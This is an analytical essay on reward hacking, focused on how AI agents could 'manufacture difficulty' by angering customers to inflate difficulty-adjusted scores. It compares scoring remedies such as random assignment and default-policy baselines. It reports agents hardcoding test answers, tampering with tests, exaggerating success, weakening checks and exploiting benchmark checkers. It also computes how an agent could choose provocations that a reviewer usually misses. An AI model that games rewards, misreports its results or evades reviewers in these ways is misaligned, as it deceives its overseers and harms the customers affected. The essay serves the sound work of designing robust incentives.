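*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews recent cases of reward hacking for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Agents have written the expected answers to tests directly into their programs, tampered with the tests and looked up published solutions. In 731 coding runs by Claude Opus 4.8, an auditing model attributed 63% of the successful solutions to retrieving a known fix. Agents working for real users have also exaggerated their success and weakened the checks on their work. No agent in these cases made its own task harder in order to get more credit.

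*HARVE* (2026) sorts ways of fooling reward models into five categories, which include citing invented legal sources and hiding errors behind polished writing. Manufactured difficulty does not appear among them either. Bercovich describes an audit that found exploitable weaknesses in over 15% of the tasks in five terminal benchmarks. The exploits ranged from faking a program's output to replacing system files. They help an agent pass the final check but do not change the task's measured difficulty.

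Cho and colleagues observed the closest behaviour to manufactured difficulty yet documented in a language model when a reward for improvement in two-attempt training lowered the quality of first answers.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence that agents don't manufacture difficulty. An agent has no reason to do so in an evaluation that sets difficulty in advance or ignores it. Investigators may also miss behaviour they are not looking for. The study of real coding sessions that Rogero cites looked specifically for exaggerated success and weakened checks, and an agent can make an error and then fix it without doing either.

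### Testing with random assignment

Developers can detect difficulty caused by an agent without knowing how the agent causes it. They assign cases to two agents at random and compare how many of each agent's cases count as hard after the run. Both agents start with the same mix of cases, apart from chance, so a large gap must come from something that happened after assignment.

Suppose agents A and B each handle 1,000 disputes, and the company rates 30% of A's cases and 45% of B's as hard. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is:

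$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{1000} + \frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{1000}} \approx 0.021$$

The gap of 15 percentage points is about seven times its standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 11 to 19 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. With only 60 cases per agent, the interval would run from −2 to 32 points, and the company could not rule out chance.

A gap this large greatly affects the score. If the reference group settles 90% of easy disputes and 50% of hard ones, the company expects 780 settlements from A and 720 from B. If both settle 780, A's residual averages 0 and B's averages +0.06, even though they did equally well with equally difficult customers.

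The gap may arise because B makes customers angry or because A calms customers who arrived angry. Rating customers' anger before the agent's first reply would help to distinguish these possibilities. If 30% of customers in both groups were angry on arrival, B added the difference, but if 45% were, A removed it.

Missing cases can also produce a gap. If A transfers its hardest customers to human staff and the company leaves those cases out, A's remaining cases will look easier than B's. The company should therefore count every case it assigned, whoever finished it.

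B may also just be bad at the job. In the *EIBench* scenarios where a user puts pressure on the model, all 15 models tested left the user in a worse state, on average, than at the start, without being rewarded for upsetting people. If B gets credit for customers it angers through clumsiness, that is still manufactured difficulty, but it doesn't show that B has learned to follow the incentive.

Or B may be more thorough. A support agent that asks whether anything else is wrong will hear about more problems, and a coding agent that runs more tests will find more errors. A's cases may contain just as many problems, including some that A never discovered.

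Finally, the gap may come from bias in the rater. Both language models that played the user in *EIBench* gave higher scores to replies from their own model, and a model that rates difficulty could have similar biases. The company could check for this by having several raters judge each case's difficulty from the customers' messages alone. This would remove the direct influence of B's wording, though the messages would still reflect how B had treated the customers.

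Benchmarks do not need random assignment if every agent gets the same tasks from the same starting state. *EntWorld*, for instance, resets its software after each run of a task that changes anything. Researchers can then compare, task by task, the ratings taken from each agent's run.

Developers would have to vary the incentive to find out whether B has learned to follow it. They could train several copies of B from the same starting point, giving only half of them credit for difficulty recorded after the run, and then assign cases to all the copies at random. If the copies trained with the credit consistently ended up with more hard cases, the credit would be the likely cause, because any clumsiness or thoroughness B already had would affect both groups alike.

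## Scoring rules that remove the incentive

A company that catches its dispute agent provoking customers can retrain it, but the agent may start provoking them again unless the company also changes the score. The company can change when it measures difficulty, which difficulties earn credit, or how it assigns cases. Each change has a drawback, usually for agents that really do get hard cases.

### Measuring difficulty before the agent acts

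The simplest remedy is pre-decision difficulty. Provoking a calm customer then scores 0.75 − 0.90 = −0.15 instead of +0.25.

CMS's *Risk Adjustment and Risk Stratification in Quality Measurement* (2023), guidance from the agency that runs Medicare, likewise advises people who design health care scores that risk factors should be present at the start of care.

The drawback is that an agent gets no credit for difficulty that arises later, even if it did not cause that difficulty. Suppose the company's payment system sometimes breaks down mid-conversation, which angers 10% of the customers who arrived calm. If the reference group settles 90% of disputes with customers who stay calm and 50% with those who turn angry, it settles 86% of disputes with customers who arrive calm. An average employee still scores zero on average if breakdowns affect all employees equally. But on a night shift where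 breakdowns anger 30% of the customers who arrive calm, the same employee settles 78% and scores −0.08, so employees have a reason to avoid that shift.

Agents also have a reason to get rid of cases that become difficult. A customer who becomes angry halfway through still counts as calm, so if the score excludes transferred cases, an agent can protect it by handing the customer to a colleague.

The measurement also has to come before the agent can prepare for it. The refrigerant plants' baseline was from before the scheme, but they apparently still manipulated it by raising their waste before regulators fixed their caps.

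### Crediting events the agent did not cause

To be fair to the night shift, the company could update a case's difficulty when the payment system fails but not when the agent upsets the customer. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) shows when a training procedure can safely use later information in this way. Reinforcement learning often subtracts a baseline, the expected result, from the agent's actual result, just as a residual score subtracts the expected outcome.

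In their example, Alice joins a football game with strangers and plays badly, but her teammate Megan is excellent and they win. A baseline that assumes Megan is average puts their chance of winning at 50%, so training credits Alice's poor play for the victory. A baseline that accounts for Megan's skill rises close to 100%, and Alice gets almost no credit. The baseline can legitimately use Megan's skill because Alice's play did not affect it.

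Mesnard and colleagues prove that later information *φ* does not bias training if it is independent of the agent's action *a*, given the situation *x* in which the agent acted:

$$P(a \mid x, \varphi) = P(a \mid x)$$

In other words, learning *φ* must reveal nothing about what the agent did. A log of payment failures normally meets this condition, but the customer's mood does not, because the agent's replies affect it. Suppose the agent is curt with half its calm customers, and that all curt replies and 10% of helpful ones cause anger. Then 91% of the calm customers who become angry got a curt reply.

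An agent's behavior can affect what even an accurate log records. An agent that drags out a conversation gives the payment system more time to fail, and so gets more credit for failures it didn't cause. CMS warns of a similar bias in scores that count events during a hospital stay, because hospitals keep patients for different lengths of time. The company could count only failures within, say, half an hour of the customer's first message.

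Much of the anger in disputes will leave no trace in a log, so someone has to read the transcript and decide who caused it. Let *q* be the chance that the reviewer correctly blames the agent for provoking a calm customer. The expected outcome then stays at 90%, while a reviewer who misses the provocation lowers it to 50%. On average, provoking scores:

$$0.25 - 0.40\,q$$

The expected score from a provocation is higher than the +0.02 for a helpful reply unless the reviewer catches at least 57.5% of provocations. If the company only cancels the credit, the reviewer has to catch 92%, because a caught agent then scores zero instead of −0.15.

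Current AI models might not meet it. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could find the earliest step responsible for a failed task. The test cases were transcripts of AI agents working together, taken from the benchmark in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). The top scores were 52% on short transcripts, which average 9 steps, and 39% on long ones, which average 29. Models were better at naming the agent responsible, with top scores of 67% and 82% respectively. The percentages for long transcripts are all multiples of 1/28, so the test probably included only 28 of them.

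Deciding whether an agent or a payment failure angered a customer is more like naming the agent than finding the step. But none of these transcripts involve angry customers, so the figures are only a rough guide. Accuracy may also improve. When asked directly, the small model Qwen2.5-7B found the right step in at most 14% of short transcripts, but a simple classifier that read the model's activations found it in 48%. Training such a classifier requires transcripts whose cause of failure is already known.

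Reviewers' errors may also favour the agent. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes "downstream contamination", in which the consequences of a mistake look worse than the mistake itself. In one transcript, a wrong click at step 12 took an agent to an irrelevant page, and its later steps were failed attempts to recover. Methods that judge each step separately tend to blame one of those later steps. Similarly, an agent's curt first reply may look trivial next to the customer's insults five messages later.

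Their own method passes suspicion back from later steps to the earlier ones they depend on. With the model Qwen3.5-9B, it found the right step in 48% of the short transcripts and 34% of the long ones, compared with 40% and 22% for the best competing method.

An agent trained against a reviewer may score higher than the reviewer's average error rate suggests, because it can choose the provocations that the reviewer usually misses. If a reviewer catches 80% of insults but only 30% of deliberate delays, an agent that deliberately delays scores +0.13.

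The opposite error penalizes honest agents. If the reviewer blames an average employee for 30% of the anger that payment failures cause, the employee averages −0.12 on those cases. It is probably safer to credit only events in a log that the agent cannot influence, and otherwise leave the difficulty at its starting value. Medicare's present-on-admission rule withholds credit in the same way when a hospital's notes are too poor to show whether a patient arrived with a condition.

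### Scoring against a default policy

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose scoring the agent as if some variable had developed under a default policy, whatever the agent did to it, so nobody has to assign blame. They developed the method for what they call delicate state, such as a person's political beliefs, where it is hard to say what a good value would be and easy to do harm on purpose.

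For the dispute agent, the company would take four steps:

1. Choose the path to remove from the causal diagram, here the one from the first reply through recorded difficulty to the score.
2. Choose a default reply *ā*, such as an ordinary helpful one.
3. Estimate the difficulty *Z* that the case would have had after the default reply.
4. Compare the real outcome with the expected outcome at that difficulty.

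If *Y* is the outcome after the agent's actual reply *a*, the score is:

$$Y_a - e(Z_{\bar a})$$

The agent's reply affects *Y* but not *Z* under the default. A customer who would have stayed calm after a helpful reply has an expected outcome of 90%, so an agent that provokes him scores −0.15.

If the company held the customer's anger at its default instead of the recorded difficulty, it would also score the settlement as if he had stayed calm. Curt and helpful replies would then both score +0.02. The agent would have no reason either to provoke customers or to avoid provoking them, and might choose curt replies just because they are shorter.

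Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default. With the payment failures from before, they give different expected outcomes for a customer who arrives calm:

| Default | What the company assumes | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed state | His mood stays as it was on arrival | 90% |
| State baseline | His mood changes as customers' moods usually do | 86% |
| Policy baseline | His mood changes as it would with a trusted agent | 90% if he would have stayed calm, 50% if not |

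The fixed state is slightly too strict here, because 10% of calm customers get angry whatever the agent does. The state baseline gives the same 86% as pre-decision difficulty. Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled option. The policy baseline would give the night shift credit for payment failures without a reviewer, but to use it the company has to simulate how the conversation would have gone.

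The trusted agent should not be the agent that the company is scoring. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) involves a similar choice. It divides credit among an agent's actions by comparing each one with random behaviour, a fixed reference policy or the agent's own usual behaviour, and it uses the last of these in training. If the agent's usual behaviour also set the default for difficulty, the agent would not be penalised for habitually provoking customers. An agent that is always curt would score +0.25, because its customers would have become angry under its usual policy too, while an agent that is always helpful would score +0.02. A company choosing between the finished agents by score would therefore pick the curt one, even though training updates would still favour helpfulness, since a single helpful reply from the curt agent would earn +0.42.

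Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in two small simulations. In one, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him, while an agent scored as if the person had stayed on the path takes the long way. When the researchers made this second agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way. Similarly, a dispute agent that upset a customer by accident would still try to settle with him.

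The other simulation was the content recommender that Krueger and colleagues had used to study context swapping. Users grow more interested in the topics they see, so a recommender can gain by making users' tastes more predictable. Under all three defaults, users' preferences drifted more slowly, without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer. The policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Context swapping also slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it.

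Preferences still drifted under the new scores, and they drifted somewhat even when recommendations were random. Removing an agent's incentive to influence something does not stop it from doing damage by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore consider their method safe only for stable variables, meaning ones that an agent rarely harms by accident. Customers' tempers may not be stable in this sense. If pressing customers to accept the first offer settles more disputes but also angers them, the dispute agent will press them, whatever the company does about recorded difficulty.

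Experiments generally cannot measure these path-specific effects beyond a single step, because nobody can observe how the same customer would have felt after a different reply. Simulation avoids this problem, but simulated customers imitate real emotions poorly. The residual makes the problem easier because it subtracts the expected outcome, so the company needs only an average, which it can get by having the trusted agent handle a random sample of similar customers. A difficulty weight multiplies the outcome, so the company would also have to know whether the customers who settled were the ones who would have been angry anyway.

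### Charging for deterioration

Instead of ignoring changes in difficulty, the company could charge the agent when a case gets harder. Potential-based shaping does this for rewards, and Ng and colleagues' proof shows why a round trip then earns nothing. Suppose a case's difficulty rises from *d₀* to *d₁*, and the company charges a fraction *k* of the extra allowance. The score is:

$$a(d_1) - e(d_1) - k\,[\,e(d_0) - e(d_1)\,]$$

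When *k* is 1, the two *e(d₁)* terms cancel and leave *a(d₁) − e(d₀)*, which is the residual under pre-decision difficulty. A full charge for every deterioration is therefore equivalent to scoring by pre-decision difficulty, and is just as unfair to the night shift.

A lower rate can be enough for some agents. Provoking a calm customer changes the dispute agent's score by 0.25 − 0.40*k*, so the agent stops gaining from it once *k* reaches 0.575, a charge of 23 points. But an agent that settled 92% of disputes whether the customer was angry or calm would gain from provocation at any rate below 1, so only the full rate removes the incentive for every agent.

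Even at the full rate, the charge and the credit cancel only if both go to the same agent. If one agent angers customers and a colleague calms them down, a shared team score has to include both the charge and the credit. In training with per-turn rewards, the charge also has to fall on the reply that caused the anger. If the customer hides the anger for two messages and then shows it, a charge applied at that point will penalise the wrong reply.

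Li and colleagues offer a more careful way to split the credit. It uses Shapley values, which average the effect of each action over every combination of the other actions. Suppose the baseline is a helpful first reply followed by an average employee's handling of the dispute:

| | Average handling | The agent's handling |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful first reply | 90% | 92% |
| Curt first reply | 50% | 75% |

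The curt reply loses 40 points with average handling and 17 with the agent's, so its share is the average, −28.5. The agent's handling adds 2 points after a helpful reply and 25 after a curt one, so its share is +13.5. The two shares sum to −15, which equals the pre-decision residual. A score that credits the agent with the full 25 points for the rescue and deducts nothing for the curt reply gives +25 instead.

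Splitting credit this way does not fix a bad reward. Li and colleagues prove that their method leaves the best policy unchanged, so if the total reward favours provocation, the redistributed reward will too.

Charging is most useful when a case has no clear starting point, as when an agent annoys a customer who later returns. If the company keeps a running account for each customer, it can deduct 40 points when he comes back angrier than when he first arrived, which cancels the new allowance. It would have to deduct the points from the agent who handled the earlier conversation, and would need to know that nothing else had upset the customer in between.

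Agents may also start to avoid telling customers things they need to hear. Shim and colleagues' simulated customers could lose patience when an agent admitted that it couldn't do something. An agent that is penalized immediately for each outburst, and gets no credit for what happens later, might promise a refund it can't deliver.

### Assigning cases at random

Risk adjustment, as CMS describes it, estimates how hospitals would compare if they all had the same mix of patients. A company that assigns customers at random gives its agents the same mix, apart from chance, so it can compare their settlement rates directly. If four customers in five arrive calm, the average employee settles 82% of cases. The dispute agent settles 88.6% when it behaves well and 75% when it provokes every calm customer. The score includes no difficulty rating, so the agent cannot gain by raising one.

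Comparing agents on raw outcomes takes many cases. With 1,000 customers per agent and settlement rates near 88.6%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two agents is about 2.8 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 1,940 customers per agent. Sorting customers by their mood on arrival would lower that number by only about 5%, since most of the variation in outcomes is between customers in the same mood.

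Random assignment also stops the company from sending angry customers to whoever handles them best. Suppose the agent and the human staff each take half of 1,000 customers, of whom 200 arrive angry. Random assignment produces 853 settlements. If the agent took all 200 angry customers and 300 calm ones, leaving the staff with only calm customers, there would be 876. The company could limit the loss by randomising a tenth of its cases and scoring only those, as long as agents couldn't tell which cases were scored.

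The remaining problem is damage to other agents' cases. If ten agents share returning customers at random, nine in ten of the returning customers an agent has upset will go to colleagues. That lowers the colleagues' settlement rates and improves the agent's rank. The company can prevent this by counting a return visit against the agent who handled the customer before.

Random assignment is not always possible. For example, patients choose hospitals, and ambulances take them to the nearest one. But a company that runs its own AI agents may only need to change the software that routes customers in order to assign them randomly.

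### Giving difficulty less weight

If the company can do none of this, it can still reduce the allowance for anger. Frankel and Kartik showed that a somewhat lower weight can make a score more accurate when agents manipulate the data. But each point the company takes off the allowance also takes a point from an employee whose customer was angry from the start, which gives employees a reason to avoid angry customers.

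The allowance also has to be low enough to deter the agent that loses least by provoking customers. An allowance of 17 points stops the dispute agent, but it would not stop an agent that did equally well with calm and angry customers. That agent would stop only when the allowance reached zero.

Medicare has begun to remove one manipulable source of diagnoses. CMS (2026) proposed to stop counting diagnoses from chart reviews unless the insurer links them to a specific visit. It has since adopted the rule for 2027, with an exception for members who switch insurers. According to JD Supra's *CMS CY 2027 Advance Notice Includes Flat Rate Increase And Modified Methodologies*, the proposed exclusion would cut payments to private plans by an average of 1.53%, or $7.12 billion.

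This can hurt people whose conditions are real. The American Academy of Family Physicians describes an earlier change in which Medicare dropped more than 2,000 diagnosis codes after reviewing conditions that private plans recorded unusually often. Critics feared doctors would do less to slow those diseases. Medicare replied that most of the codes were unspecific and predicted costs poorly. If that is right, dropping them lost little accuracy. The dispute company could likewise ignore the agent's description of a customer's mood and keep using what the customer wrote before the first reply.

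### Comparing the remedies

An agent can manufacture difficulty by making a case worse, by inflating the record or by starting badly to lower its own baseline. The remedies differ in which of these they prevent:

| Remedy | What it needs | What it prevents | New distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-decision difficulty | A rating from before the agent's first contact | Making cases worse and starting badly; inflating the record only if someone else writes it | Dropping cases that turn hard |
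| Credit for outside events | Independent logs or a reliable reviewer | All three, as far as the logs or reviewer are right | Provocation that looks like someone else's fault |
| Default policy | A correct diagram, a trusted default and usually a simulation | All three, if the diagram includes their paths | Carelessness about harm that the score leaves out |
| Charge for deterioration | Measurements before and after each change | Making cases worse and starting badly; inflating the record only after the first measurement | Avoiding honest bad news |
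| Random assignment, raw outcomes | Control over assignment and many cases | All three | Leaving upset customers to colleagues |
| Less weight on difficulty | A change to the formula | None completely, unless the weight is zero | Avoiding hard cases |

Random assignment is probably the best choice for a company that controls its own routing, because it doesn't depend on a correct diagram or a good reviewer. If the company needs specialists for angry customers, it could randomise a small share of cases and adjust the rest for pre-decision difficulty, with extra credit for payment failures that its own systems record. If agents then score well on the adjusted cases but not on the randomised ones, they can probably still exploit the adjustment.
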